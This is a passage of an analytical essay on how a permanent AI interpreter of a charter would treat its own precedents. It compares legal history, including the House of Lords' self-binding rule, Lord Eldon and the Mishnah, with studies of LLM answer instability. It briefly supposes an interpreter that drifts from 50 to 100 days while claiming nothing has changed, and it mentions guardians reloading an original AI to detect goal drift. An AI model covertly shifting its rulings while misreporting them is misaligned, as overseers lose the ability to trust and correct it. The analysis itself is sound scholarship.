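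The most important difference is that the interpreter can read the founding text. If it does so in every round, the text changes what it believes before it looks at any past ruling. Suppose the wording is nine times as likely to appear in a charter that means 50 days as in one that means 70. The interpreter's odds in favour of 50 days then rise from 4:6 to 36:6. A chain of learners who choose at random would settle on the 50-day reading about 86% of the time, which matches how confident the interpreter would be from the text alone. In the long run, the rulings passed along the chain add nothing, so the outcome depends on how well the interpreter reads the text.

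In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (2011), Perfors and Navarro tested whether something outside a chain of learners can shape the outcome. They taught people made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and colour, then taught each person's answers to the next person, in chains of twenty. When the squares fell into clear groups by size or by colour, the words came to divide them mainly by that feature. There were only two chains for each set of squares, so the evidence is preliminary.

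The disputes people bring may shape an interpreter's categories more than the founding text does. If nearly all its cases come from hospitals, its categories may come to suit hospitals, whether or not the text draws the same distinctions. New facts keep the case law from reflecting only the interpreter's prior assumptions, but they may not bring it closer to the text.

### Is it wrong for case law to leave the text?

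When the limit is fixed at 50 days, every gap counts as a fault. Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether case law should be judged this way.

Gary Lawson defends a similar position in *The Constitutional Case Against Precedent* (1994). American courts refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution because the Constitution is the higher law. Lawson argues that they should refuse to follow a conflicting precedent for the same reason. In *The Intrinsically Corrupting Influence of Precedent* (2005), Michael Stokes Paulsen argues that courts don't need a precedent that reads the text correctly and shouldn't follow one that reads it wrongly. On this view, once the interpreter sees that the limit is 50 days, its earlier ruling of 52 days doesn't bind it.

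The best reply is that the interpreter can compare a precedent only with its present reading of the text, which may be worse. Lawson can answer that an old ruling may be good evidence of what the text means, so a court can give it weight without being bound by it. Lawson's answer seems right when the interpreter has found a new argument or a clear mistake in the old ruling. It is less convincing when the interpreter's estimate has only moved from 52 days to 50 and may move back next month.

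David Strauss argues in *Common Law Constitutional Interpretation* (1996) that American constitutional law has developed mainly through cases and is often better for it. He rejects the assumption that the law has to come from the text. The First Amendment's words on free speech have not changed since 1791, but the strong modern protection of political dissent grew out of judicial opinions written from 1919 onwards. Strauss still values the text, partly because it gives people who disagree some common ground.

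His argument is stronger when nobody can amend the text. Suppose a charter only limits how long someone can keep a record, and new software can reconstruct a deleted record from other people's files. The charter might then protect nobody, and case law would be the only way to adapt it.

But Strauss relies on the experience of many judges over a long time, a defence of tradition that goes back to Edmund Burke. *Partnering with the Dead to Govern the Unborn* examines the justifications for precedent that Burke's writings offer and concludes that each has some philosophical drawback. The defence is also harder to apply to the AI interpreter, whose tradition contains the experience of only one judge. And Strauss's defence of deliberate development covers an interpreter that openly extends the charter to reconstructed records and gives its reasons, but not one that goes from 50 days to 100 in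 25 rulings while saying each time that nothing has changed.

A more radical possibility is that the text never had a fixed meaning for the cases to move away from. *Might Laws be Interpretive Works in Progress* (Schroeder 2025) explores the idea that laws are interpretive objects. If later rulings help determine what the charter's law is, we cannot assume from the start that the limit is 50 days, because that is the question in dispute. Even so, people would want to know whether the interpreter had moved the limit on purpose.

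William Baude takes a position between these in *Constitutional Liquidation* (2019). He draws on James Madison, who expected practice to "liquidate", or settle, the meaning of unclear provisions. On Baude's account, liquidation requires an unclear text, a course of deliberate practice, and a settlement that opponents and the public come to accept. Madison opposed the first national bank in 1791 because he thought it unconstitutional. As president, he signed a bill for a second one in 1816 because he believed practice and public acceptance had settled the question.

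Suppose "necessary" rules out any limit below 45 days or above 55 but allows any limit in between. An early line of well-argued rulings for 52 days could then settle the limit without drifting from the text, but a ruling for 56 would be a mistake. This answers Paulsen's dilemma for cases within the range, where a precedent can be useful without either repeating the text or departing from it.

It is harder to say who would accept a permanent interpreter's settlement. Madison could point to several Congresses and to voters who might have turned against the bank. People who live under a permanent interpreter can't overturn its rulings by voting, so their silence may show only that they have given up. The interpreter's agreement with its earlier rulings can't replace their agreement.

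The edges of the range are also open to interpretation, and a clinic at 56 days will argue that the text leaves that period open too. The interpreter could make such arguments harder by publishing the range and its reasons before deciding any cases near the edges. The clinic would then have to show that the original range was wrong, not just that 56 is close to 55.

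## What happened to courts that bound themselves to their own decisions?

In 1898 Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, held that it could never depart from its own decisions on points of law, and it kept to this rule until 1966. The House of Lords is the upper chamber of Parliament, and its senior judges (the Law Lords) heard final appeals. A permanent interpreter under strict stare decisis would follow almost the same rule. But Parliament could pass an Act to undo a bad ruling by the Law Lords, and nobody can undo a permanent interpreter's rulings that way.

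### The House of Lords binds itself

A London council had used a legal power to take over a tram company's lines, and the two sides disagreed about the price. *Modern Jurisprudence in the House of Lords* (Langbein, 1968) explains that the council wanted to pay what the lines had cost to build, less depreciation, while the company wanted a price based on its earnings. The House of Lords had already rejected the company's method in 1894, in an appeal between the same two parties. The company could win in 1898 only if the House overruled that decision.

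In *London Street Tramways v London County Council*, Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, said that the House of Lords had no power to overrule its own decisions. He accepted that this would sometimes cause hardship, and that lawyers might come to think a judgment wrong. He considered this a much smaller problem than the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question, which would leave no real final court. Only an Act of Parliament could correct the House's mistakes. According to a summary of the case, he made an exception for a decision that had overlooked a statute, because such a decision rested on a mistake of fact.

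Halsbury claimed that the rule was centuries old, but Langbein reports that scholars found his history unconvincing. Halsbury's prediction of chaos was also doubtful. The Privy Council, which heard final appeals from the colonies and had many of the same judges, did not consider itself absolutely bound by its own judgments. *Precedents in the Court of Appeal* points out that this caused no disastrous inconvenience.

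The Law Lords soon looked for ways around their own rule. They could not overrule a decision, but they could distinguish it from the case before them, and they sometimes did so on very weak grounds. In 1962, for example, stevedores who had dropped a drum of chemicals relied on a 1924 decision of the House to limit what they owed the drum's owner. Lord Reid answered that the House could confine an earlier decision if its reasoning was obscure, if it was inconsistent with established principles, or if it was much wider than the case had required. The stevedores lost, and the 1924 decision officially remained good law.

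*Departing from Precedent* (Reed, 2023) mentions the phrase "judicial gymnastics" for drawing weak distinctions to avoid applying a precedent. Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, adds that these distinctions themselves made the law less certain. A lawyer could be sure that an unpopular precedent would stand, but not that the House would apply it to her client. A permanent interpreter under the same rule would have the same reason to draw weak distinctions. If it had wrongly allowed clinics to keep a record for 70 days and could not overrule that decision, it might start treating every clinic that kept one for 65 days as a special case.

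Lawyers disagreed about how much harm the rule did. Langbein quotes A. W. B. Simpson, who thought the House had lost very little in 1898 because it had rarely refused to follow its own decisions before then. Langbein replies that the rule mainly deterred people from suing, since nobody wants to pay for an appeal that is certain to fail. The number of bad results in the law reports would therefore understate the harm, just as the interpreter's files would understate the harm of its 70-day ruling.

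### How the House stopped, and how often it has overruled itself since

On 26 July 1966, Lord Gardiner, the Lord Chancellor, read out a Practice Statement on behalf of himself and the Law Lords. In it, the House of Lords (1966) called precedent an "indispensable foundation" of the law but recognised that following it too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. From then on, the House would treat its past decisions as normally binding but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". It would keep in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

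No case before the House had raised the question. A permanent interpreter could likewise free itself at any time with the same sort of announcement. But the House had gained new members since 1898, including Gardiner, who before taking office had co-written an essay calling for a supreme court that could reconsider any earlier decision. An interpreter trained from the start to regard its rulings as irreversible would have no new member like Gardiner to question that view.

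The House overruled none of its earlier decisions in the first year. It seems to have first used the power in 1972, in the case of a six-year-old boy who had got through a broken railway fence and been injured on a live rail. In 1929, it had held that occupiers owed trespassers no duty of care. The House overruled that decision and held that the railway had owed the boy a limited duty.

In *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court* (2024), Lord Burrows, a judge on that court, counts 14 cases between 1966 and 2009 in which the House of Lords overruled itself and at least one judge on the winning side cited the Practice Statement. That is about one every three years. The Supreme Court had done so in only three cases by March 2024. Burrows notes that the scholar Alan Paterson put the House's total at almost 25.

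Neither figure includes every change of mind, because both courts have also overruled decisions without mentioning the Practice Statement. In 2018, for example, the Supreme Court overruled a 2007 decision about interest on money that the tax authority had to repay, although neither side had asked it to. The change saved the authority some £4 to £5 billion. Burrows suspects that judges may sometimes not mention the power because they don't want to draw attention to it, or because overruling colleagues is awkward. He thinks they should say openly what they are doing.

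A court can also discard the reasoning behind a decision before it discards the decision. In the 1970s, the House of Lords held in *Anns v Merton* that a council's building inspectors owed a duty of care to tenants whose flats had defective foundations. It based this mainly on a general two-stage test for negligence. The House later rejected the test in a case about auditors, but councils continued to owe the duty until another case overruled *Anns*, about 13 years after the original decision.

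Rose (2022), another Supreme Court justice, notes that the House worded its power broadly but judges have applied it narrowly. The usual explanation is that legal questions often have more than one tenable answer, so if a majority could replace one tenable view with another, a third case could bring back the first. Reed calls this caution essential for a court whose judges sit in changing panels. An AI interpreter whose readings vary would need the same caution, even though it has no changing panels.

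The Supreme Court normally sits with five justices but uses at least seven when someone asks it to overrule one of its own decisions, so that five judges don't simply replace the view of an earlier five. Adding copies of the interpreter would do much less to make a reversal credible than adding judges does, because the copies would tend to share the same mistakes.

The UK Supreme Court still uses its power to overrule itself. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, a 2014 decision about people who lack the mental capacity to choose where they live. The 2014 majority held that such a person is deprived of liberty if carers supervise and control her continuously and she is not free to leave. Under this "acid test", it did not matter whether she was happy with the arrangement or lived in an ordinary home.

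The justices found the mistake by going back to the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court's interpretation of it, which British law on this point is supposed to follow. The Strasbourg court had never adopted an acid test and had continued to weigh all the circumstances of each case. This resembles drift, because a domestic court had replaced a broad inquiry with a simpler rule that the Convention and its case law did not support.

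By 2026, all four judges in the 2014 majority had left the court, and the seven justices included Lord Hodge, who had dissented in 2014. The justices could also compare their court's rulings with another court's, whereas a permanent interpreter would have only the founding text and its current reading of it.

Correcting the mistake was disruptive. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) warns that the judgment allows no grace period, even though many official guidance documents still rely on the old test.

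### Can a court be bound by precedent to follow precedent?

The 1898 decision raises a logical puzzle, which the philosopher Peter Suber discusses in *Amendment by Interpretation*. Suppose the permanent interpreter rules, "I must follow my own past rulings." By the next day, that is itself a past ruling. If the interpreter already has to follow past rulings, it has to follow this one, but then the ruling adds nothing. If it doesn't already have to, the ruling gives it no reason to start. Suber writes that the 1898 rule justified itself and would not have stopped a court that had decided to reject precedent.

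It is just as puzzling that the House could drop the rule in 1966. To do so, it had to depart from the 1898 decision, which that decision prohibited. The House seems to have had no power to do this unless the rule had never bound it in the way Halsbury claimed.

One solution is to say that the rule was always a practice rather than ordinary law, and a court can change its practices. The 1966 announcement supports this, because the Law Lords made it without deciding a case and said they were modifying their "present practice". But Halsbury had used the rule to decide a case, and the tram company lost because of it.

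Another solution is that rules about precedent depend on whether judges and officials accept them. On this view, the 1966 change succeeded because lawyers, lower courts and Parliament accepted it, whether or not the old rule allowed it. Suber suggests that the House of Lords may not have had the power to release itself until it claimed that power. This explanation seems better because it accounts for both why the rule worked for 68 years and why it ended so easily.

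It also means a permanent interpreter can't make its rulings irreversible just by declaring them so. The founding text could require it to follow its rulings, and that duty would not depend on any precedent. But the interpreter would still decide what following a ruling means and which cases a ruling covers. Suber quotes Benjamin Hoadly, an eighteenth-century bishop, who said of anyone with absolute authority to interpret the laws that "it is he who is truly the Law Giver".

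### How other mistakes ended

Courts have taken anything from one year to almost a century to abandon rules that they later considered wrong.

| Rule | Adopted | Ended | Years | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting a crime that turns out to be impossible may be no offence | 1985 | 1986 | 1 | House of Lords |
| The acid test for deprivation of liberty | 2014 | 2026 | 12 | UK Supreme Court |
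| Foreseeing a partner's crime is enough for guilt | 1984 | 2016 | 32 | UK Supreme Court and Privy Council |
| Occupiers owe trespassers no duty of care | 1929 | 1972 | 43 | House of Lords |
| Antitrust law does not cover baseball | 1922 | 1998, in part | 76 | US Congress |
| Federal courts may ignore state case law on general questions | 1842 | 1938 | 96 | US Supreme Court |

These are all mistakes that somebody eventually corrected. The list can't show how many others have survived, or how long a typical mistake lasts.

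The one-year mistake is the most encouraging for a permanent interpreter, because a judge who had helped to make it also helped to correct it. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), a woman had bought a video recorder she believed was stolen, but nobody could prove it was. The House of Lords held that she had not attempted to handle stolen goods, although Parliament had passed an Act in 1981 to make people liable for attempting the impossible. A year later, in *R v Shivpuri*, the House overruled *Anderton v Ryan* and upheld the conviction of a man who had carried harmless vegetable matter that he thought was an illegal drug.

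Lord Bridge had been in the majority in the first case and gave the main judgment in the second. He could find no honest way to distinguish the two, and he thought the House should correct a serious error quickly. He also credited a harshly worded article by the legal scholar Glanville Williams. He did not think anyone could have innocently relied on the old rule, since it only helped people who believed they were committing a crime.

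So a court can sometimes admit a recent mistake without new judges. Bridge needed a new case that made the problem obvious and a critic with a better argument, and a permanent interpreter could have both. But it would have to be willing to read harsh criticism of its own rulings, and people would have to think that criticism was worth writing.

The law of joint enterprise took much longer to correct. *Chan Wing-Siu* (1984) was an appeal from Hong Kong about a killing during a robbery. The Privy Council held that a person who takes part in one crime is also guilty of a further crime by his partner if he foresaw that the partner might commit it. A robber who knew that his partner might stab someone could therefore be guilty of murder without wanting anyone hurt. The House of Lords later adopted this approach for England.

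In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court, sitting jointly with the Privy Council, held that the law had gone wrong in 1984. Foreseeing the further crime is evidence that a person intended to help with it, but not the same as intending to help. The judges had heard a much fuller review of the older cases than their predecessors had. They also thought it wrong that a helper could be guilty of murder with a less blameworthy state of mind than the killer needed.

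The correction came late for people already in prison. The court said that anyone who had missed the deadline to appeal would need exceptional permission and have to show substantial injustice, and that a conviction under the old law was not enough by itself. An interpreter that hears millions of cases a year would face this problem on a much larger scale whenever it admitted an old mistake.

*Swift v. Tyson* (1842) is closer to the records charter because it depended on the meaning of a few words in a text. A US statute of 1789 told federal courts to apply "the laws of the several states" in certain cases. The Supreme Court decided that "laws" meant statutes and local customs, not state courts' decisions on general questions such as commercial law. It hoped that state courts would come to follow the federal ones and make the rules uniform across the country.

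The state courts mostly kept to their own views, and people learned to exploit the difference between state and federal rulings. In one notorious case, a Kentucky taxi company wanted to enforce an exclusive contract that Kentucky's courts would have rejected. It reincorporated in Tennessee, which let it sue in federal court, where it won in 1928.

The Supreme Court overruled *Swift* ten years later in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, although neither side had asked it to. Justice Brandeis cited research into an early draft of the 1789 statute, which suggested that the Court had misread the statute. He said the Court would not have abandoned such an old and widely used doctrine for that reason alone, but he also argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional.

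A permanent interpreter could use historical research like this if the drafts of the founding text survive. But with no rival courts, nobody could seek out a more favorable one as the taxi company did. That would be fairer, but it would also remove one of the clearer signs that something is wrong.

Baseball's antitrust exemption shows what can happen when judges wait for a legislature to act. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law did not apply to professional baseball, because putting on games was a local business, not interstate commerce. The ruling became harder to defend as the Court broadened its definition of interstate commerce and broadcasters carried games across the country.

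The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed baseball's antitrust exemption in 1953, partly because the business had developed for thirty years on the understanding that it was exempt. The Court then refused to extend the exemption to boxing or football, and admitted in the football case that it would have decided the baseball question differently if it were new. In 1972 Curt Flood, a player whose team had traded him against his wishes, asked the Court to end the exemption. The Court called it an anomaly but kept it, and said Congress should deal with any inconsistency. In 1998 Congress ended the exemption for the employment of major-league players but left the rest in place.

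The Court could at least refer Flood to Congress. A permanent interpreter that kept a ruling it considered an anomaly could not refer the losing side to anyone. Courts are usually slower to correct their readings of statutes than their other rulings because a legislature can correct those readings for them. This reason does not apply when no legislature can amend the text. Burrows doubts that it is a good reason even in Britain, because Parliament rarely finds time for technical law reform.

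### A judge who heard appeals against himself

Lord Eldon is probably the nearest historical example of a single judge with lasting power. He was Lord Chancellor for almost 25 years between 1801 and 1827 and dominated the Court of Chancery. People could appeal his decisions to the House of Lords, but he normally presided there too.

Chancery began by giving relief when the ordinary courts' rules produced an unjust result, and its early chancellors relied on conscience more than precedent. The seventeenth-century lawyer John Selden joked that this was like making each chancellor's foot the standard measure of length. Later chancellors, especially Lord Nottingham and Lord Hardwicke, turned much of this discretion into settled doctrine, and Eldon went further. He said in 1818 that nothing would pain him more on leaving office than to have justified the complaint that equity "varies like the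 Chancellor's foot".

Lord Eldon treated the Court of Chancery's earlier decisions as binding, although no higher court made him do so. He wanted equity to have fixed principles, which he would apply to the circumstances of each case. This made the court more predictable, but it lost much of the flexibility that had justified keeping it separate. Eldon was also notoriously slow, because he worried about each decision and how it would affect later ones. Parliament set up an inquiry into Chancery's delays while he was still in office, and in the 1870s it merged the court with the others.

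Eldon's career suggests that a powerful judge may bind himself without any rule requiring it, simply because he does not want to look arbitrary. A permanent interpreter trained to value consistency could do the same, even if its designers had told it that it was free to reconsider. Chancery got new chancellors after Eldon and eventually a reforming Parliament, but the interpreter would have no successor and no legislature to reform it. Still, one man's temperament is weak evidence about how an AI would behave, and equity had begun to harden into fixed rules long before Eldon.

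### Greater in wisdom and in number

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, says that only a court greater in both wisdom and number can annul another court's decision. The same passage explains why the Mishnah records minority opinions when the law follows the majority. One reason it gives is that a later court may want to rely on them.

Taken literally, this rule would have stopped nearly all change, because later rabbis generally regarded earlier ones as wiser. A later high court also couldn't exceed an earlier one in number, since the court always had 71 members. The twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides explained that "number" meant all the scholars of the time who accepted the court's decision.

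He also limited the rule to decrees, which are new rules that a court makes for the community. If an earlier court had only interpreted scripture, a later high court that reads the text differently may follow its own reading, even if it is the lesser of the two. He based this on a verse in Deuteronomy that tells people to go to the judge of their own day.

Even decrees could sometimes be overturned. In the third century, a rabbinic court permitted oil made by non-Jews, which an old decree had prohibited. The Talmud explains that a lesser court could lift the ban because most of the people had never adopted it. Other authorities argued that a decree might not apply where the danger that had prompted it no longer existed.

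If a court had to exceed an earlier one in both wisdom and number to overturn it, as the literal rule requires, a permanent interpreter would find it almost impossible to remove its early mistakes. It could never outnumber itself, and it would become wiser only if it learned something. Maimonides's version would let it correct all of those mistakes, because its only job is to interpret a text. But his reason depends on there being a new judge in each generation, and the same interpreter would serve in every generation. To give its later self something like the Mishnah's minority opinions, it would have to write down the best answer it had rejected.

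### What the statistics show

The US Supreme Court has never treated its past decisions as absolutely binding, but it seldom overrules them. The political scientist David Schultz counted 145 constitutional precedents that it overruled between 1789 and 2020, equal to about 0.6% of the 25,544 opinions and judgments it issued after oral argument in that period. This figure doesn't measure how often the Court followed a precedent it thought wrong, since most decisions are never seriously challenged, and it excludes precedents that the Court narrowed without overruling.

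Spriggs and Hansford, in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent*, also looked at these less drastic responses. They took 182 cases, nearly all of those the Court decided in its 1991 and 1995 terms, and used the lawyers' briefs to list the precedents that each opinion might have discussed. The list came to 10,842 precedents, or about 60 a case. They used *Shepard's Citations*, a legal reference work, to see whether the Court had followed each precedent, treated it negatively (for example, by distinguishing, limiting or overruling it) or done neither.

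The Court was more likely to follow a precedent if it had followed it before, if the precedent was relevant, or if it was ideologically close to the justices in the majority. Past criticism of a precedent made strongly negative treatment more likely. Spriggs and Hansford conclude that the Court's earlier treatment of a precedent influences the justices. This fits the idea that repetition entrenches a ruling, but justices who ignored a precedent's history would also tend to approve a sound one repeatedly.

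In earlier work, the same researchers found that the Court was more likely to overrule a precedent that was ideologically distant from the current justices, or one that had been decided by a bare majority and qualified in separate opinions. A lone interpreter would produce no split votes or separate opinions, so nothing would mark its weakest rulings unless it recorded its confidence in each one.

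Old precedents also lose influence without anyone overruling them. In a 2013 study, Ryan Black and James Spriggs found that the Court becomes less likely to cite a decision as it ages. Some of this decline may be good, since conditions change and newer cases restate the useful parts of older ones. Lawyers and judges also find recent cases easier to remember. A permanent interpreter with a complete, searchable record of its cases might cite a ruling from three centuries ago as readily as one from last week, so it could revive a forgotten mistake at any time.

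Following precedent doesn't guarantee that the law will settle. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer studied 461 state appeal rulings on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. They found that states went in different directions, and that the courts were responding partly to how plaintiffs framed their claims and to the relative economic power of the two sides.

### Does precedent constrain the Supreme Court at all?

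If judges follow only the precedents they agree with, we can learn little about being bound from the history of courts like the US Supreme Court. Frederick Schauer argued in 2007 that stare decisis has rarely had much influence there. He proposed that a court has a real norm of precedent only if it needs a better reason to discard a decision than the belief that the decision is wrong. Edmundson (2007) quotes and largely accepts this test in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*. If a court meets the test, we should be able to find some cases in which its judges followed a decision they would otherwise have rejected.

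Schauer relied partly on work by the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who checked how justices who had dissented from an important decision voted when the same issue came back. Dissenters are the useful group because a justice who agreed with the original decision would vote the same way with or without stare decisis. The dissenters stuck to their original view in roughly nine votes out of ten.

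Edmundson replies that a weak norm is still a norm. Baseball's infield fly rule seldom affects a game, but it is still one of the rules. He also thinks that much of precedent's effect is on judges who have no strong opinion, because it saves them from having to form one. Segal and Spaeth's method would miss this effect, since a justice who dissented in an important case probably did have a strong opinion.

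Some judges also clearly pass Schauer's test. Lord Reid dissented in 1961 when the House of Lords held that conspiring to corrupt public morals was a crime. In 1972 he still thought that decision was wrong, but he voted to follow it because he did not believe the Practice Statement allowed the House to reverse every decision it disagreed with. The US Supreme Court justices who ruled against Curt Flood that year are another example, although they were also relying on Congress to act.

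Schauer and Edmundson are probably each right about different cases. Precedent seems to restrain judges on technical questions, and occasionally on important ones, but it often fails when they care strongly about the result. A permanent interpreter that behaved the same way would be least predictable in the disputes that mattered most to people.

The effect of precedent would at least be easier to test with an AI interpreter than with a human judge, who can't decide a case again without knowing about the precedent. Someone could give one copy of the AI the charter and the facts of a 58-day case, give another copy the same material plus the earlier 60-day ruling, and repeat this many times. If both copies ruled for the record-keeper equally often, the precedent would be having no effect on the result.

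## How would an AI carry its past rulings, and what do present systems do with theirs?

A human judge can look up an old case, remember one from that morning, and develop over the years a general sense of how such cases come out. An AI could carry its past rulings in three similar ways. It could search a written log of them. It could have earlier rulings in its context, the text a model can read while it writes an answer. Or its makers could train it on its rulings, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text.

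Theories of precedent assume that a court can pick out one old ruling and follow it, distinguish it or overrule it. How far an AI can do this depends on where it stores the ruling.

### A log, a context and a set of weights

Suppose the interpreter keeps a log of its rulings, and a clinic brings a 58-day case. A search program finds the most similar rulings, including the one that allowed 60 days, and copies them into the interpreter's context. Both sides can see the results, so the loser can complain that the search missed a case. The interpreter can follow one ruling and distinguish another. To overrule the 60-day ruling, it adds a note that the ruling is no longer law.

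That note does not appear on the rulings that relied on the old one. If the interpreter has since allowed 55, 57 and 59 days because of the 60-day ruling, the search may find those three for the 58-day clinic, with nothing in them to show that the 60-day ruling no longer stands. The log would also need to record which rulings depend on which.

Whoever writes the search program has a good deal of power over the law, because the interpreter can't follow a ruling that the search doesn't find. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) argues more generally that computation moves discretion out of the courtroom and into choices about training data, thresholds and exceptions. He is disputing a book that looks forward to computers removing legal uncertainty. With a log of past rulings, some of that discretion moves into deciding which cases count as similar.

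A ruling can also be in the interpreter's context because the interpreter made it earlier in the same session. Such a ruling is easy to see and delete, but nobody chose it for its relevance. Two copies of the interpreter that had heard different cases would have different precedents in their contexts. Context size is limited, so the oldest rulings eventually drop out of a long session.

Training is the hardest of the three to reconcile with legal doctrine. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the answers in the training examples more likely. Afterwards, no identifiable part of the weights contains the 60-day ruling, so nobody can read it there, limit it to clinics or strike it out. Markou quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who observes that a new precedent can supersede an old one, whereas in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally".

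A crude model shows the difference between overruling old decisions and adding a new one to the training data. Suppose training makes the interpreter apply the average of the limits in its past rulings, and it has twenty rulings that allow 60 days. It then decides that the limit should be 50. If it overruled the old decisions, the limit would fall to 50 at once. If its makers only added the new ruling to the training data, the average would fall to about 59.5, and it would take 180 rulings at 50 days to bring it down to 51. Real training is more flexible because engineers can give new examples extra weight, but they would have to decide how much.

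Weights therefore work less like stare decisis than like *jurisprudence constante*, in which a long line of decisions counts for much more than a single one. Caputo suggests in a footnote that this civil-law doctrine might be worth exploring for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. The resemblance is incomplete because a Louisiana judge can reread the civil code and reject the whole line, while an AI interpreter trained on those decisions would reread the text with weights they had already changed.

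The makers could remove the twenty old rulings from the training data and train again from an earlier copy. That would be a real overruling, but the people who edited the data would carry it out. Any training on past rulings also weakens a safeguard in Forethought's scenario, where guardians reload the original AI to check that the working copies' goals have not changed. An interpreter that learned from its cases would differ from the original in harmless ways, and the guardians would have to tell these changes from corruption. Freezing the weights and keeping all the case law in the log would be simpler.

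### When two copies rule at once

Even in a perfect log, the order of rulings can change the law. Suppose one copy of the interpreter estimates the limit at 47 days and is hearing a 49-day case, while another estimates it at 60 days and is hearing a 52-day case. If the first copy files its ruling first, it forbids 49 days, and the second must then forbid 52. If the second copy files first, it allows 52 days, and the first must then allow 49. The order, and so the law on both periods, depends on how much each copy has to read and how busy its computer is.

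This would happen constantly. A million cases a year is about 114 an hour, so if a copy files its ruling an hour after consulting the log, it rules without knowing about some 114 other rulings. The problem would be worst at the start. An interpreter that decides cases one after another has a free choice in only about nine of its first hundred cases about days, because its earlier rulings settle the rest. If copies worked in parallel, those deciding the first hundred or so cases would all see an empty log. About twenty of those cases would fall between 40 and 60 days, where the copies' estimates differ, so some of the rulings would probably contradict one another within the first hour.

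The interpreter could put related cases in a queue, but it would have to judge which cases were related before it had heard them, and people would wait longer. Ordering rulings by the date of the claim would stop computer speed from affecting the order, but would encourage litigants to race to court. It might be better for the copies to hold back their rulings on any open question, compare drafts and publish one joint ruling. That would lose some of the advantage of having many copies, though mostly in the early years, when most of the open questions arise.

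Once a ruling is in a shared log, the copies create the opposite problem, because they all apply it immediately. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, point out that legal precedents develop gradually through individual cases, which leaves time for review and correction. As soon as its makers release it, an AI can repeat a built-in judgement call across millions of conversations. If a million cases a year were spread evenly between 0 and 100 days, a mistaken 70-day ruling would produce about 550 more wrong rulings in its first day.

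### Asking the same question twenty times

Identical copies of an AI would cause less trouble if they always gave the same answers. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge who had settled a child custody dispute with a coin toss. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, start from this case and ask whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, also decide hard cases partly by chance.

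Researchers took 500 US federal appeals on which the three judges had split two to one. An AI summarised each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and giving the facts and the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then put each question to three models 20 times in the same words. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, to zero.

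Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Two copies would disagree less often than these figures suggest, because one stray answer in 20 makes a question count as unstable. Two of a model's answers picked at random would differ 10% of the time on a question it answered 19 to 1, and 44% of the time on one it answered 14 to 6.

The companies don't publish enough about their systems for outsiders to be sure why this happens. One possible cause is that computers round off long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on which server does the work and how busy it is. If that is the cause, the load on the machines could affect what a copy rules as well as which copy rules first.

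A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had only weighed the arguments differently. One question that divided all three models, about free speech in advertising, depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary". The records charter also depends on the word "necessary".

These models are now old. More recent evidence comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. One of the researchers wrote 310 requests for refunds, insurance payments and the like, all meant to be close calls under nine real policies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, asked four times about each, gave mixed answers on 65. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then asked six times about each of those 65, gave mixed answers on 20. Both models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of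 this variation was deliberate. Even so, recent models can still give different answers to the same close case.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language, using questions with two possible answers. All the models were inconsistent when the form of the question varied, and their answers matched human judgements only moderately at best. Some models gave nearly the same answer to every question. An interpreter that did this would be very predictable but often wrong, which is one reason not to judge an interpreter by its consistency alone.

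Using several different models instead of several copies of one model might not help much. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. The grading rules did not cover some points, and on those the examiners split between two coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 adopted the majority's reading or came close to it. If models built by different companies tend to choose the same side of an open question, their agreement is weak evidence that the other side is wrong.

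### How consistent are human judges?

Researchers can compare similar cases, since they can't erase a judge's memory and give her the same case again. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates were deciding whether to release people accused of fairly minor crimes without requiring upfront payment.

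The researchers paired cases that were close on features such as the offence and the defendant's age. A single magistrate decided both cases in a pair the same way 76% of the time. Two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short set of yes-or-no questions could predict at least 85% of their decisions, but each magistrate seemed to follow different rules.

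We can't directly compare the 76% with the figures for AI models, because the models saw identical questions, while the magistrates saw cases that only looked alike in the court's data. Court forms contained errors, and magistrates heard things at the hearing that were never entered in the database, so some of the apparent inconsistency was probably a sensible response to different facts. On the other hand, the researchers had removed about 18% of the cases because none of their simple models could explain them, which may have made the magistrates look more consistent than they were.

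The gap between 76% and 55% suggests that much of a court's unpredictability comes from not knowing which judge will hear the case, and a permanent interpreter would remove that part even if it ignored precedent. But the interpreter's peculiarities would affect everyone, rather than only one magistrate's share of the defendants.

### Clinging to a first answer

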